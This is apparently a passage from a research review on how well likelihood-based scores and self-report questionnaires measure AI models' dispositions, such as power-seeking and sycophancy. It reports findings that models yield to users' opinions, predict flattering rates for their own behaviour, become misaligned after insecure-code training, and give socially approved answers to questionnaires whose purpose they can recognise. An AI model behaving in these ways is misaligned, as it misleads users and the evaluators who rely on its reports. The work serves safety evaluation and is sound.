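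The two averages correlate negatively across people or models that differ mainly in the trait, and positively across those that differ mainly in bias. For anxiety and related feelings, the correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the models. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models to bias.

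High reliability didn't rule out wording effects. On instruments with few or no reversed items, alpha for the models ranged from .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with this measure of consistency at −.95. The researchers repeated the test under ten conditions, varying whether earlier questions stayed visible, whether the answer scale was flipped, and whether they used written answers or the logits of the next token. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95, so the wording effect remained even when they used probabilities instead of written answers.

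The 81–90% is the share of the differences between models that bias accounts for, not its share of any one model's score. If developers train their assistants to have much the same personality, a modest bias can account for most of the differences that remain. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones, though still more than twice that of the average human respondent. Some items, such as one about enjoying parties, make little sense for a language model. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the models lack stable dispositions or the instruments fail to detect them. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire, which is a bad sign for safety testers.

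### Option order

Changing the order of the options can't change what an answer means, so any effect it has on the score is an error. Testers can often remove this error by presenting each item in both orders and averaging the log-odds. Suppose the odds on accepting control of the servers are 2 to 1 when that option is "A", and 1 to 4 when it is "B". The log-odds are +0.69 and −1.39. Their average, −0.35, is equivalent to a 41% probability of accepting, and half their difference, 1.04, is the bias toward "A". Averaging removes the error completely if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of "A" in both orders.

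Swapping two answer options changes both the letter and the position of each, and these can have separate effects. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomized letters and positions separately and found that models' preference for certain letters was usually stronger than their preference for certain positions, and that the letter preference persisted in larger models. *GYROval* (2026) cites experiments in which GPT-3.5 and Falcon 7B chose much more evenly among the options when the letters were removed and the content of the options was scored instead.

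Changing the order of the options can barely affect a model's overall score while changing its answers to individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options in a social bias test that includes an "unknown" option. Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items flipped between "unknown" and a substantive answer. A tester looking for the few items on which a model seeks power therefore can't rely on a stable overall rate.

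Balancing the order of the options does not always remove the effect of wording. In a yes/no question, the word "yes", its position and the approving verdict all go together. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them by asking ten frontier models about moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased when Huang reversed the question, but with neutral labels and every order balanced, it still had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whether the question was about approving or opposing the action. To cancel this pull, a tester has to ask the question in both directions and average the results.

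Rewording a neutral question as a yes/no question can change the result. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this rewording increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English, depending on the model, though it tested models from an earlier generation.

### Paraphrase

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical reason why log-probabilities can change when a prompt is paraphrased. To a first approximation, the change in the next token's log-probability is at most the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts, multiplied by how steeply the log-probability changes with the representation. They found that models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them, so this upper limit stays high. That allows large changes in log-probability but doesn't show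 that they occur.

Some of the measured changes come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same exam questions in 12 templates. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The same change in scoring raised the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from .30 to .92. However, these tests have correct answers, which keep a capable model's responses steady, and a test of dispositions can't count on that steadiness.

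Averaging over paraphrases reduces the error, but adding items to a single template doesn't. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score. For log-probabilities from one model at a fixed temperature, with no judge and no sampling noise, it reduces to:

variance = σ²(items) / *N* + σ²(wordings) / *V* + σ²(items × wordings) / (*N* × *V*)

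*N* is the number of items and *V* the number of wordings. The last term covers wordings that affect some items more than others. Suppose the three standard deviations are 30, 5 and 10 percentage points. With 100 items in one wording, the standard error is 5.9 points. With 10,000 items it is still 5.0, because adding items doesn't reduce the error from the wording. With 100 items in ten wordings it is 3.4.

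The effect of wording varies from test to test. In Messing's examples, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score on a safety benchmark and 2.7% on MMLU, so most of the effort to reduce variance belonged on other sources. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines preferences, which are closer to dispositions. It typically attributes 1–20% of the variance in models' choices to the prompt and 3–43% to the pair of things being compared. Averaging over paraphrases can't remove a fault they all share. If every version of the power-seeking item spells out a motive for each option, the average will include the effect of those motives.

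### Choice of items

Different test items can produce very different scores without any error in the model's answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared a model trained to write insecure code with a control model. The insecure-code model scored 32 points lower on alignment when asked for a wish, but the difference was two points when a user complained about a husband. A test of questions about wishes and ruling the world would therefore make the training look very harmful, while a test of everyday requests would show almost no effect.

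The score also depends on how settled a model is on each item. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven frontier models changed their verdict on a moral question after a user disagreed. They compared each reply with a rerun that left out the user's objection. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the reruns. On the ten items where its own answers had been most evenly divided, the increase was 91.7 points. A tester could therefore raise or lower the score considerably by changing the proportion of such items.

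More items make the average more precise, but it remains an average over the kind of item the tester chose. Haiku's rates of 25% and 88% would probably not have converged even if people and models had written ten times as many questions in the same way. Testers can address this by deciding which situations the score should represent, drawing items from those, and reporting results separately for each type. Scores based on longer replies have the same problem. *EigenBench* (2025) compares models by having them judge one another's responses. Its ratings for kindness were fairly steady across three collections of scenarios, but GPT-4.1 ranked third of five models on one collection and last on another.

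### Telling context from noise

Defenders of these scores can object that a real disposition should depend on the situation. A cautious model might decline control of the servers when a stranger offers it but accept when the verified owner asks for help in an emergency. Psychologists had the same debate about people, and many came to see a trait as a typical level of behavior plus a stable pattern of responses to situations. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) describes this pattern as an "if-then" signature. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) found that stable differences between people accounted for only about 27% of the variation in their psychological expression. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behavior as *Y* = τ + *s*(*X*) + ε, where τ is the stable level, *s*(*X*) is the response to situation *X*, and ε is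 noise.

The objection holds for changes in the situation, but not for changes that come from swapping letters. Repeating the same text can't separate *s*(*X*) from ε in log-probabilities, so the tester has to present the same situation in new words. If five paraphrases of the stranger's offer give log-odds between −2.3 and −1.7 for accepting, and five paraphrases of the owner's request give values between 0.7 and 1.3, the model is responding to the situation. If both sets range from −3 to +3, the tester can't distinguish a response to the situation from noise.

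Huang and Zhang ran a check of this kind on written answers. In some conversations the user asserted the opposite verdict, and in others the user only challenged the answer. Model rankings were similar across different strengths of opinion (average correlation .82) and across different strengths of challenge (.88). But the rankings for opinions were almost uncorrelated with the rankings for challenges (−.01), and this remained true when the researchers paraphrased every line and used 80 new items. Yielding to an opinion and yielding to a challenge therefore seem to be separate tendencies that a single sycophancy score combines.

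*Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 study, tested models that earlier training had pushed toward a Hitler persona. Their rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3% to 19% across system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), with no clear pattern. The prompts may have really changed the models' behavior, but without several paraphrases of each prompt, we can't tell how much of the range comes from their exact wording.

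In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for stable responses on a larger scale. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality and emotional intensity, five times each. They split the variance in the ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive reactions to particular words, and noise. The distinctive reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average. The five repetitions used the same prompt, so they rule out sampling noise as the source of these reactions but not the prompt's wording. A model's distinctive reactions on one quality were easier to predict from its own reactions on the other qualities than from other models' reactions, which is better evidence against an effect of wording. We don't yet know whether these reactions predict what the models do elsewhere.

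A model can also have stable dispositions when its answers are unstable. Huang took the same moral dilemmas that the yes/no questions with such large biases had covered, and had the models rate both courses of action in each, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. A single combination chosen at random preserved the order of a model's views across dilemmas well, with a coefficient of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The ratings also agreed with decisions that the models stated in their own words, at a median correlation of 0.87.

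## Do a model's stated preferences predict its choices in concrete situations?

Many disposition tests use general questions about the model itself, such as whether it would want more power than its tasks require. Even if the model gives the same answer however the question is worded, it may choose differently when an administrator offers it control of the company's servers. Economists have long studied the same problem in people.

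### Stated and revealed preferences

A shopper who says she cares about animal welfare but always buys the cheapest eggs has a stated preference that differs from her revealed one. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) note in *Alignment Revisited* that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially acceptable answers, while real choices involve trade-offs.

Economists often describe a choice among options with the conditional logit formula, which applies softmax to the value a person places on each option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that has to answer with a single token follows exactly this rule, with its logits in place of the values. The log-odds on the power-seeking item would then measure how much more the model values control than restraint. But the same study found that models often weighted identical investments differently when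 their labels or positions changed, so the logits also include a preference for labels.

The idea that choices have consequences applies less well to models. The shopper pays for her eggs and eats them, but a model that answers "B" to a written dilemma gives up nothing. For this reason, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that Gu and colleagues' concrete cases are only hypothetical. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the task they had chosen. The models showed clear tendencies under this stricter test. For example, all 20 avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Most other studies use "revealed preference" more loosely, for any choice in a concrete case. Even a model that performs its chosen task in text has not acted with tools.

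### From a principle to a case

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete cases for each. They asked every general question in ten paraphrases and counted how often the model endorsed a principle. The deviation is the difference between this frequency and how often the model followed the same principle in the concrete cases. A model that endorses the sacrifice in nine of ten paraphrases but makes it in only half of the cases has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on one question about risk GPT-4.1 reached the maximum of 1.

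Some of the deviations look like real inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to what they contribute. When a colleague who contributed less than others insisted on equal bonuses, the model attributed the demand to self-interest. When the model played the employee who contributed less, it explained the same demand by saying that performance is hard to measure.

Other deviations may occur only because the general question and the specific case don't match. In answer to a general question, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five. It would also swerve a car into one person to save five, but it wouldn't swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a deviation, but accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money in a partner,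 and in the matching cases the model chooses a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". The first answer is a belief about people and the second is role-play, so neither is the model's own preference.

Gu and colleagues also conclude that context changed GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more than Gemini's, because the KL divergence, another measure of the gap, averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. But they computed it from the same counts of answers. The same change in answers also produces a larger KL divergence when the general answers are nearly unanimous. For example, a fall of 39 percentage points gives 1.18 if it starts from 99%, but 0.32 if it starts from 70%. GPT-4.1's higher figure may therefore only mean that it answered the general questions more uniformly.

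The third model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions even though the prompts required a choice, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. It did choose sides in the concrete cases, so the results depend heavily on how a study treats neutral answers.

### How neutral answers change the correlation

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models under three sets of rules. They got each model's stated ranking of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, by asking which of two values it preferred in general. They got its revealed ranking by having it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, many about risks from AI, that set the values against one another. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is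 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

When the models had to choose a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, the correlation rose for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings.

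For example, suppose a model ranks truthfulness, protection, respect and creativity in that order when it has to choose in the dilemmas. When asked in general terms, it clearly prefers truthfulness to respect and protection to creativity, but it has no clear preference in the other four pairs.

If the model has to choose on every pair, a bias toward the option labeled "A" decides the pairs where it has no clear preference. With the values listed alphabetically, this bias makes creativity and protection each beat both respect and truthfulness. Protection then has three wins, creativity two, truthfulness one and respect none. If the model may answer neutrally, only its two clear preferences count, protection over creativity and truthfulness over respect, so protection and truthfulness tie for first place.

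Now suppose the model may also answer "depends", and does so in all but two easy dilemmas. In one, it helps a novelist invent facts, so it chooses creativity over truthfulness. In the other, it accepts an adult's decision to go on a slightly risky hike, so it chooses respect over protection.

| Neutral answers allowed | Stated ranking | Revealed ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Protection, creativity, truthfulness, respect | Truthfulness, protection, respect, creativity | 0 |
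| General questions only | Truthfulness and protection tie, then respect and creativity | Truthfulness, protection, respect, creativity | 0.89 |
| Both parts | Truthfulness and protection tie, then respect and creativity | Creativity and respect tie, then truthfulness and protection | −1 |

The model has the same inclinations in all three rows. The second row removes arbitrary answers from the stated ranking. The third removes the close dilemmas, which carried most of the information about the model's priorities. The ranking that remains depends on which easy cases happened to be in the test, and two other easy cases could have produced a correlation of 1.

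The higher correlation in the second condition is therefore probably a better estimate, but it covers only the pairs on which a model takes a side. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the replies to the general questions. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them has only 12 left for ranking the values.

The right rule for the concrete cases depends on how people will use the model. The forced choice matches the situation of a model that has to act at once, but some models can ask their supervisor. If such a model responds to the offer of server control by asking who approved it, a test that drops this answer as neutral leaves out the most reassuring behavior it could have recorded.

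A likelihood-based score on two lettered options forces a choice but keeps the strength of the preference. When the score is averaged over both orders of the options, a toss-up gives each option a share near 50%, and a tester could leave such pairs out of the ranking. This might help as much as a neutral option did, but Mahajan and colleagues used written answers and did not try it.

The link between capability and consistency depended on which answers the researchers allowed. More capable models were no more consistent than others when every question forced a choice (a correlation of −0.2 across 16 models), but they were clearly more consistent when the general questions allowed neutral answers (0.58). The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices agree less with the ranking, and it consistently did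 so for the Claude models.

### Ranking models is different from predicting one model

The claim that stated preferences predict behavior can mean two things. One is that models with higher scores on a disposition also show more of it in their behavior, which is what a buyer needs to choose the least power-seeking of several models. The other is that a single model more often shows the dispositions on which it scores higher, which is what a developer needs to decide which of the model's faults to fix first.

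Either claim can be true when the other is false. In this invented example, a model's score is the share of its questionnaire answers that suggest it would flatter users or take power it doesn't need, and its conduct is how often it does so in realistic situations.

| Model | Flattery score | Power score | Flattery in conduct | Power-seeking in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 60% | 50% | 5% |
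| Y | 20% | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Z | 30% | 80% | 70% | 15% |

Both scores rank the three models in the correct order. But a developer who relied on them would conclude that each model's main problem is power-seeking, even though each flatters users far more often than it takes power. A questionnaire can also describe each model well but rank the models poorly. This can happen if all models have much the same profile, because the small differences between their scores are then mostly noise.

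Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested both claims with 25 models. They reworded 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as general advice, such as recommending that people put themselves in another person's shoes. They rated each model's agreement with these statements on a scale from 1 to 7. For each statement, they generated up to 16 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between an action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. After three people checked every scenario, 2,262 remained.

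The models answered in their own words, but had to recommend one of the two actions in no more than two sentences. Another language model then identified which action each reply recommended. Its labels matched the researchers' own in all 100 replies they checked. The researchers compared these recommendations with self-reports only for scenarios on which people were divided, because on the others a model might give the obviously right advice whatever its general leaning.

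All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can favor thinking before acting and still recommend acting quickly in most cases if waiting would do enough harm. In one scenario, a user must book a cheap trip within five minutes or lose the offer. Comparing the models with each other gives stronger evidence, because they all faced the same scenarios. Their self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice.

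One possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people ask models about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about behaviors on which language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales had excellent internal consistency by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93.

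Each model then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 replies on the same five traits. Across the models, self-reports and human ratings had an average correlation of only .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40. For guardedness it was −.14, even though human raters and language-model judges agreed fairly well on how guarded each model was (.63).

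Noise in the ratings can't explain the low average. The ratings' reliability was between .31 and .62, so by Spearman's formula a perfect questionnaire could still have correlated with them at .55 to .78. The results for single traits are much less certain because the sample has only 25 models. For example, the interval for guardedness runs from −.49 to .16.

Log-probabilities were available for seven of the models in the study. For these, the average written answers matched the averages implied by the probabilities almost perfectly (.999), so using the probabilities instead would hardly have changed the results. Even within the questionnaire, answers to general statements did not predict answers to concrete scenarios. Some items described a scenario with four options, and the models' rankings on these were unrelated to their rankings on general statements about the same tendency (average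 correlation −.07).

Contreras also found that a self-report can look valid when the judges are language models but not when they are people. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was just significant (*p* = .04) in a single test.

### Predicting one model across traits and situations

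Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the second claim by checking whether a model that agrees more with one statement than with another also follows the first more often in its advice. They found no consistent relationship. For several traits in several models the relationship was negative, meaning that stronger agreement went with less of the behavior. They interpret the negative slopes mainly as evidence that the self-reports do not predict the advice, and they advise against treating them as a stable reversal that a tester could correct by flipping the sign.

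*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behavior on nine tests. Each test measured a behavior under many conditions. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, across different exam subjects. Accurate self-knowledge should let a model predict in which subjects it gives in more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, which was wrong and didn't distinguish between subjects.

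Blandfort and Pawar averaged the correlations between predicted and measured rates over models and tests:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |
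| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior at least as well as its own answers did. General knowledge of how AI assistants behave therefore explains the .24 better than self-knowledge does. Asking about the model itself did clearly make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general.

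These were explicit predictions of rates, not likelihood-based scores, but self-report items ask for the same kind of self-description. To be informative about one model specifically, a score must correlate with that model's behavior and also add to what other models' average behavior already predicts. Blandfort and Pawar measured this addition as the correlation that remained after accounting for that average. Self-predictions from a description added nothing detectable (.04). Those made after seeing the questions added a little (.12), though this could reflect reading the questions well rather than self-knowledge. A score can add little where models are alike, and in *AI Revealed Preferences*, the preferences of two models over ten types of question typically correlated at about .79.

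A profile can also predict broad trends correctly but fail in particular situations. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues developed a method called latent profiling to test for this in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025). They had nine small open models play people of various ages, regions and levels of education. Each simulated person filled in a short survey on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and on its openness to other views. Then pairs discussed the topic, and another model rated their final agreement from 1 to 5.

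With Google's Gemma 3 12B, agreement fell as expected, from 3.76 when the partners' survey answers matched to 1.90 when they were as far apart as possible. But partners who both disliked something agreed much less (2.6) than partners who both liked it (4.8), although the survey answers matched equally well in both cases. Among the most strongly opposed partners, those with the lowest openness scores agreed the most. Seven of the nine models showed the expected overall effect of openness and five showed the expected overall effect of differing views, but no more than one model passed any of the four finer tests.

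These failures are weak evidence about the models' own dispositions, since the models were playing people. The openness survey also used yes/no questions, which are prone to bias. Still, a power-seeking score could similarly correlate with behavior across many situations but be wrong about the few in which a model could gain real power.

### When self-reports do predict behavior

The strongest objection to these negative results is that researchers often ask questions that are too broad. In people, broad personality traits seldom correlate with specific acts above about .20, while a stated intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about .47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared broad and specific questions in 11 models. For example, they asked a model whether it is cautious, and whether it intends to turn over cards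 carefully in the card game it is about to play. Within each model, they varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated the model's answers with its behavior.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people. The broad questions reached at most .07 on the same three tasks. The results were different when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

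| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

The questionnaire seems to have influenced the sycophantic behavior it was supposed to predict. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two settings (.59), but their sycophantic behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−.02). A model's answers about yielding to others stayed in the conversation and shaped what it did next. Testers normally take a likelihood-based score from a separate prompt, so the right-hand column is the relevant one.

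Models' answers to questions about honesty predicted how honestly they behaved in a fresh conversation, so self-reports are sometimes informative. The result for implicit bias was just as stable but in the wrong direction, since models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. Over all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations.

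Experiments that give models a new disposition provide better evidence that models can describe themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained one model to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to get its conversation partner to say a particular word. None of the training examples described the behavior. The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The risk-taking model described itself correctly in 100% of its answers, and the insecure-code model in 85%. The third model's answers fit its target word in 56% or 66% of cases, depending on the word.

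Adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity produced correct self-descriptions about as often as the training did. A single internal change may therefore explain why the model both chooses risk and calls itself risk-seeking, without requiring it to observe itself. But the directions for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated, so an accurate answer about one trait is no reason to trust the model's answers about others.

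Other experiments have found similar results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to weigh the features of options in randomly chosen proportions and found that the models could report these proportions accurately. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which models rated themselves as more harmful after training made them misaligned, and as less harmful again after further training corrected them.

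These findings are compatible with the cases where self-reports fail to predict behavior. The training in such experiments strongly changes one aspect of a model's behavior, and researchers then ask the model about that same aspect. The dispositions that safety researchers care about usually come from ordinary training, vary with the situation and differ only slightly between models. Self-reports may therefore reveal a large, recent change in a model without showing which of two normal assistants flatters users more.

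Developers could try to train self-knowledge directly. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it more accurately than other models trained on the same data, which suggests they had some access to information about themselves that the others lacked. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on records of its own behavior, the models improved only at the kind of prediction they had practiced. The training also changed their behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

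## Does the fault lie in the log-probability or in the question asked?

Critics of likelihood-based scores often conflate two choices. A tester chooses whether to read the model's answer from probabilities or from written text, and whether to ask self-report items or scenario items. When the probabilities of answers to self-report items fail to predict behavior, either choice could be the cause, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

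Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, cover three of the four combinations. They gave models questionnaires and read the answers both as text and as probabilities. They also measured the probabilities of fixed replies to real people's messages. Taubenfeld and colleagues cover the fourth with advice scenarios that models answered in their own words. So do Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, who estimate how often a model's free replies are sycophantic.

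| | Read from probabilities | Read from written text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report item | Song and colleagues: probabilities of numbered answers to questionnaires | Song and colleagues: written answers to the same questionnaires |
| Scenario item | Song and colleagues: probabilities of fixed replies to real messages | Taubenfeld and colleagues: recommendations in written advice; Angell and colleagues: sycophancy in free replies |

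### Changing one choice at a time

Song and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models a 40-item questionnaire about values and scored it in two ways, from the models' probabilities and from their written answers. Each method ranked ten values, such as benevolence and power. The two rankings correlated at .54 to .98, with an average of .79. Contreras found closer agreement on a different questionnaire.

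The researchers also compared the questionnaire probabilities with the probabilities that the same four models gave to realistic replies. Both measures used probabilities and only the question differed, but their average correlation was just .34. Changing the question therefore altered these models' profiles much more than changing how the answer was read.

The comparison covers only four models, and it is somewhat biased toward blaming the question. An answer to a questionnaire is a single choice from a short list, so the probabilities and the written answer have little room to differ. A reply to a user can run to a hundred words and is one of countless replies the model could write, so reading probabilities might distort the results much more there. Song and colleagues didn't test this because they consider the available methods for labeling the values in free replies too prone to error.

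### Questionnaires against realistic replies

The main experiment used eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model filled in four questionnaires: a long and a short one on the ten values, and a long and a short one on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models wrote their answers, and every item appeared with its options in both orders.

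The realistic replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 messages from chatbot users and people seeking advice, with five possible replies to each. A group of 681 people rated how similar these replies were to their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. A reply has the label "power", for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with people's questionnaire scores for power. A model's score for power is the average log-probability of the replies with that label, where each reply's log-probability is summed over all its tokens.

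Song and colleagues then correlated the rankings from the different measures and averaged over the eight models:

| Comparison | Ten values | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

The short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones, so their agreement is weak evidence of validity. It does show that the models' answers were consistent enough to correlate with something. Individual models' correlations vary widely around the averages, from −.11 to .72 for values and from −.80 to .90 for traits. The trait correlations for single models are especially unreliable because, with only five traits, swapping two adjacent ones in an otherwise identical ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1.

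A stable trait should also make a model respond similarly to different items about that trait. On the long questionnaires, an item's label (the value or trait it measures) explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers for values and 49% for personality. With randomly shuffled labels, the figures were 23% and 9%. A habit of agreeing with everything can't fully explain this consistency on the personality questionnaire, because 16 of its 44 items are reverse-scored. But in the reply probabilities, the labels explained about 4% of the variation for values and 2% for personality, no more than shuffled labels did.

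### Can models tell what an item measures?

Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires consistently because they recognize what the items measure. The item "has a forgiving nature" is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness. A Value Portrait item also labeled agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and nothing in its wording indicates the trait.

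To test this, they showed seven of the models each item with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every correct match and makes no false ones. The average was between .69 and .83 for the four questionnaires and .09 for the realistic replies. Software that only compares the meanings of texts matched 77–81% of questionnaire items to the right definition, but only 11–26% of the replies.

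A model that can tell what an item measures can give the socially desirable answer to every item about kindness without being especially kind to users. It can do this without realizing that it is being tested, which is a separate problem that matters more for agents. But the recognition test alone doesn't prove that models use this ability when they answer. The score for realistic replies may also be low because many of them express their labeled trait only weakly.

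The researchers therefore rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five models, which chance could explain (*p* = .078). Agreement with the reply probabilities rose from .31 to .42 for values and from .26 to .46 for traits.

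This experiment is the best evidence that recognizable wording creates some of the consistency. But the rewriting also made the items narrower. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation, so even a real trait would produce less uniform answers to the new items. We would need people's answers to the same rewritten items to know how much less uniform. The wording also doesn't explain the whole profile, since the models' rankings on the original and rewritten items still correlated at .72 for values and .65 for traits.

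Training a model as an assistant seems to strengthen its response to such cues. Across four pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the values explained 42% of the variation in the base models and 61% in the tuned ones with the original items. With the rewritten items, they explained 45% in both. The increase was smaller for the rewritten items in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few for statistical significance.

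Song and colleagues found a similar contrast with demographic personas. They told seven models to answer as, for example, a young person or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with the cosine, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged .60 for the long values questionnaire and −.03 for the reply probabilities. Relative to the spread of each profile, the changes on the questionnaires were more than three times as large as the differences between real groups. The models seem to have learned which values people associate with each group and to exaggerate them when asked about values directly.

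### Misleading questionnaires or noisy probabilities?

Song and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires are misleading. They think models recognize the items and give the approved answers, and that the reply probabilities are closer to how the models treat users. But the two measures would also show low agreement if the models did have the traits they report and the reply probabilities were too noisy to show them, as a defender of the questionnaires could argue.

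The log-probabilities of the replies may not measure the models' dispositions. For Qwen 2.5 72B, replies labeled "benevolence" had an average log-probability of −162, and replies labeled "power" had −198. Taken literally, a typical benevolent reply is quadrillions of times as probable as a typical power-oriented one. Most of this difference probably comes from the length of the replies and how common their words are. Benevolence also ranked first in seven of the eight models, perhaps because they share a disposition or because the benevolent replies are short or conventionally worded.

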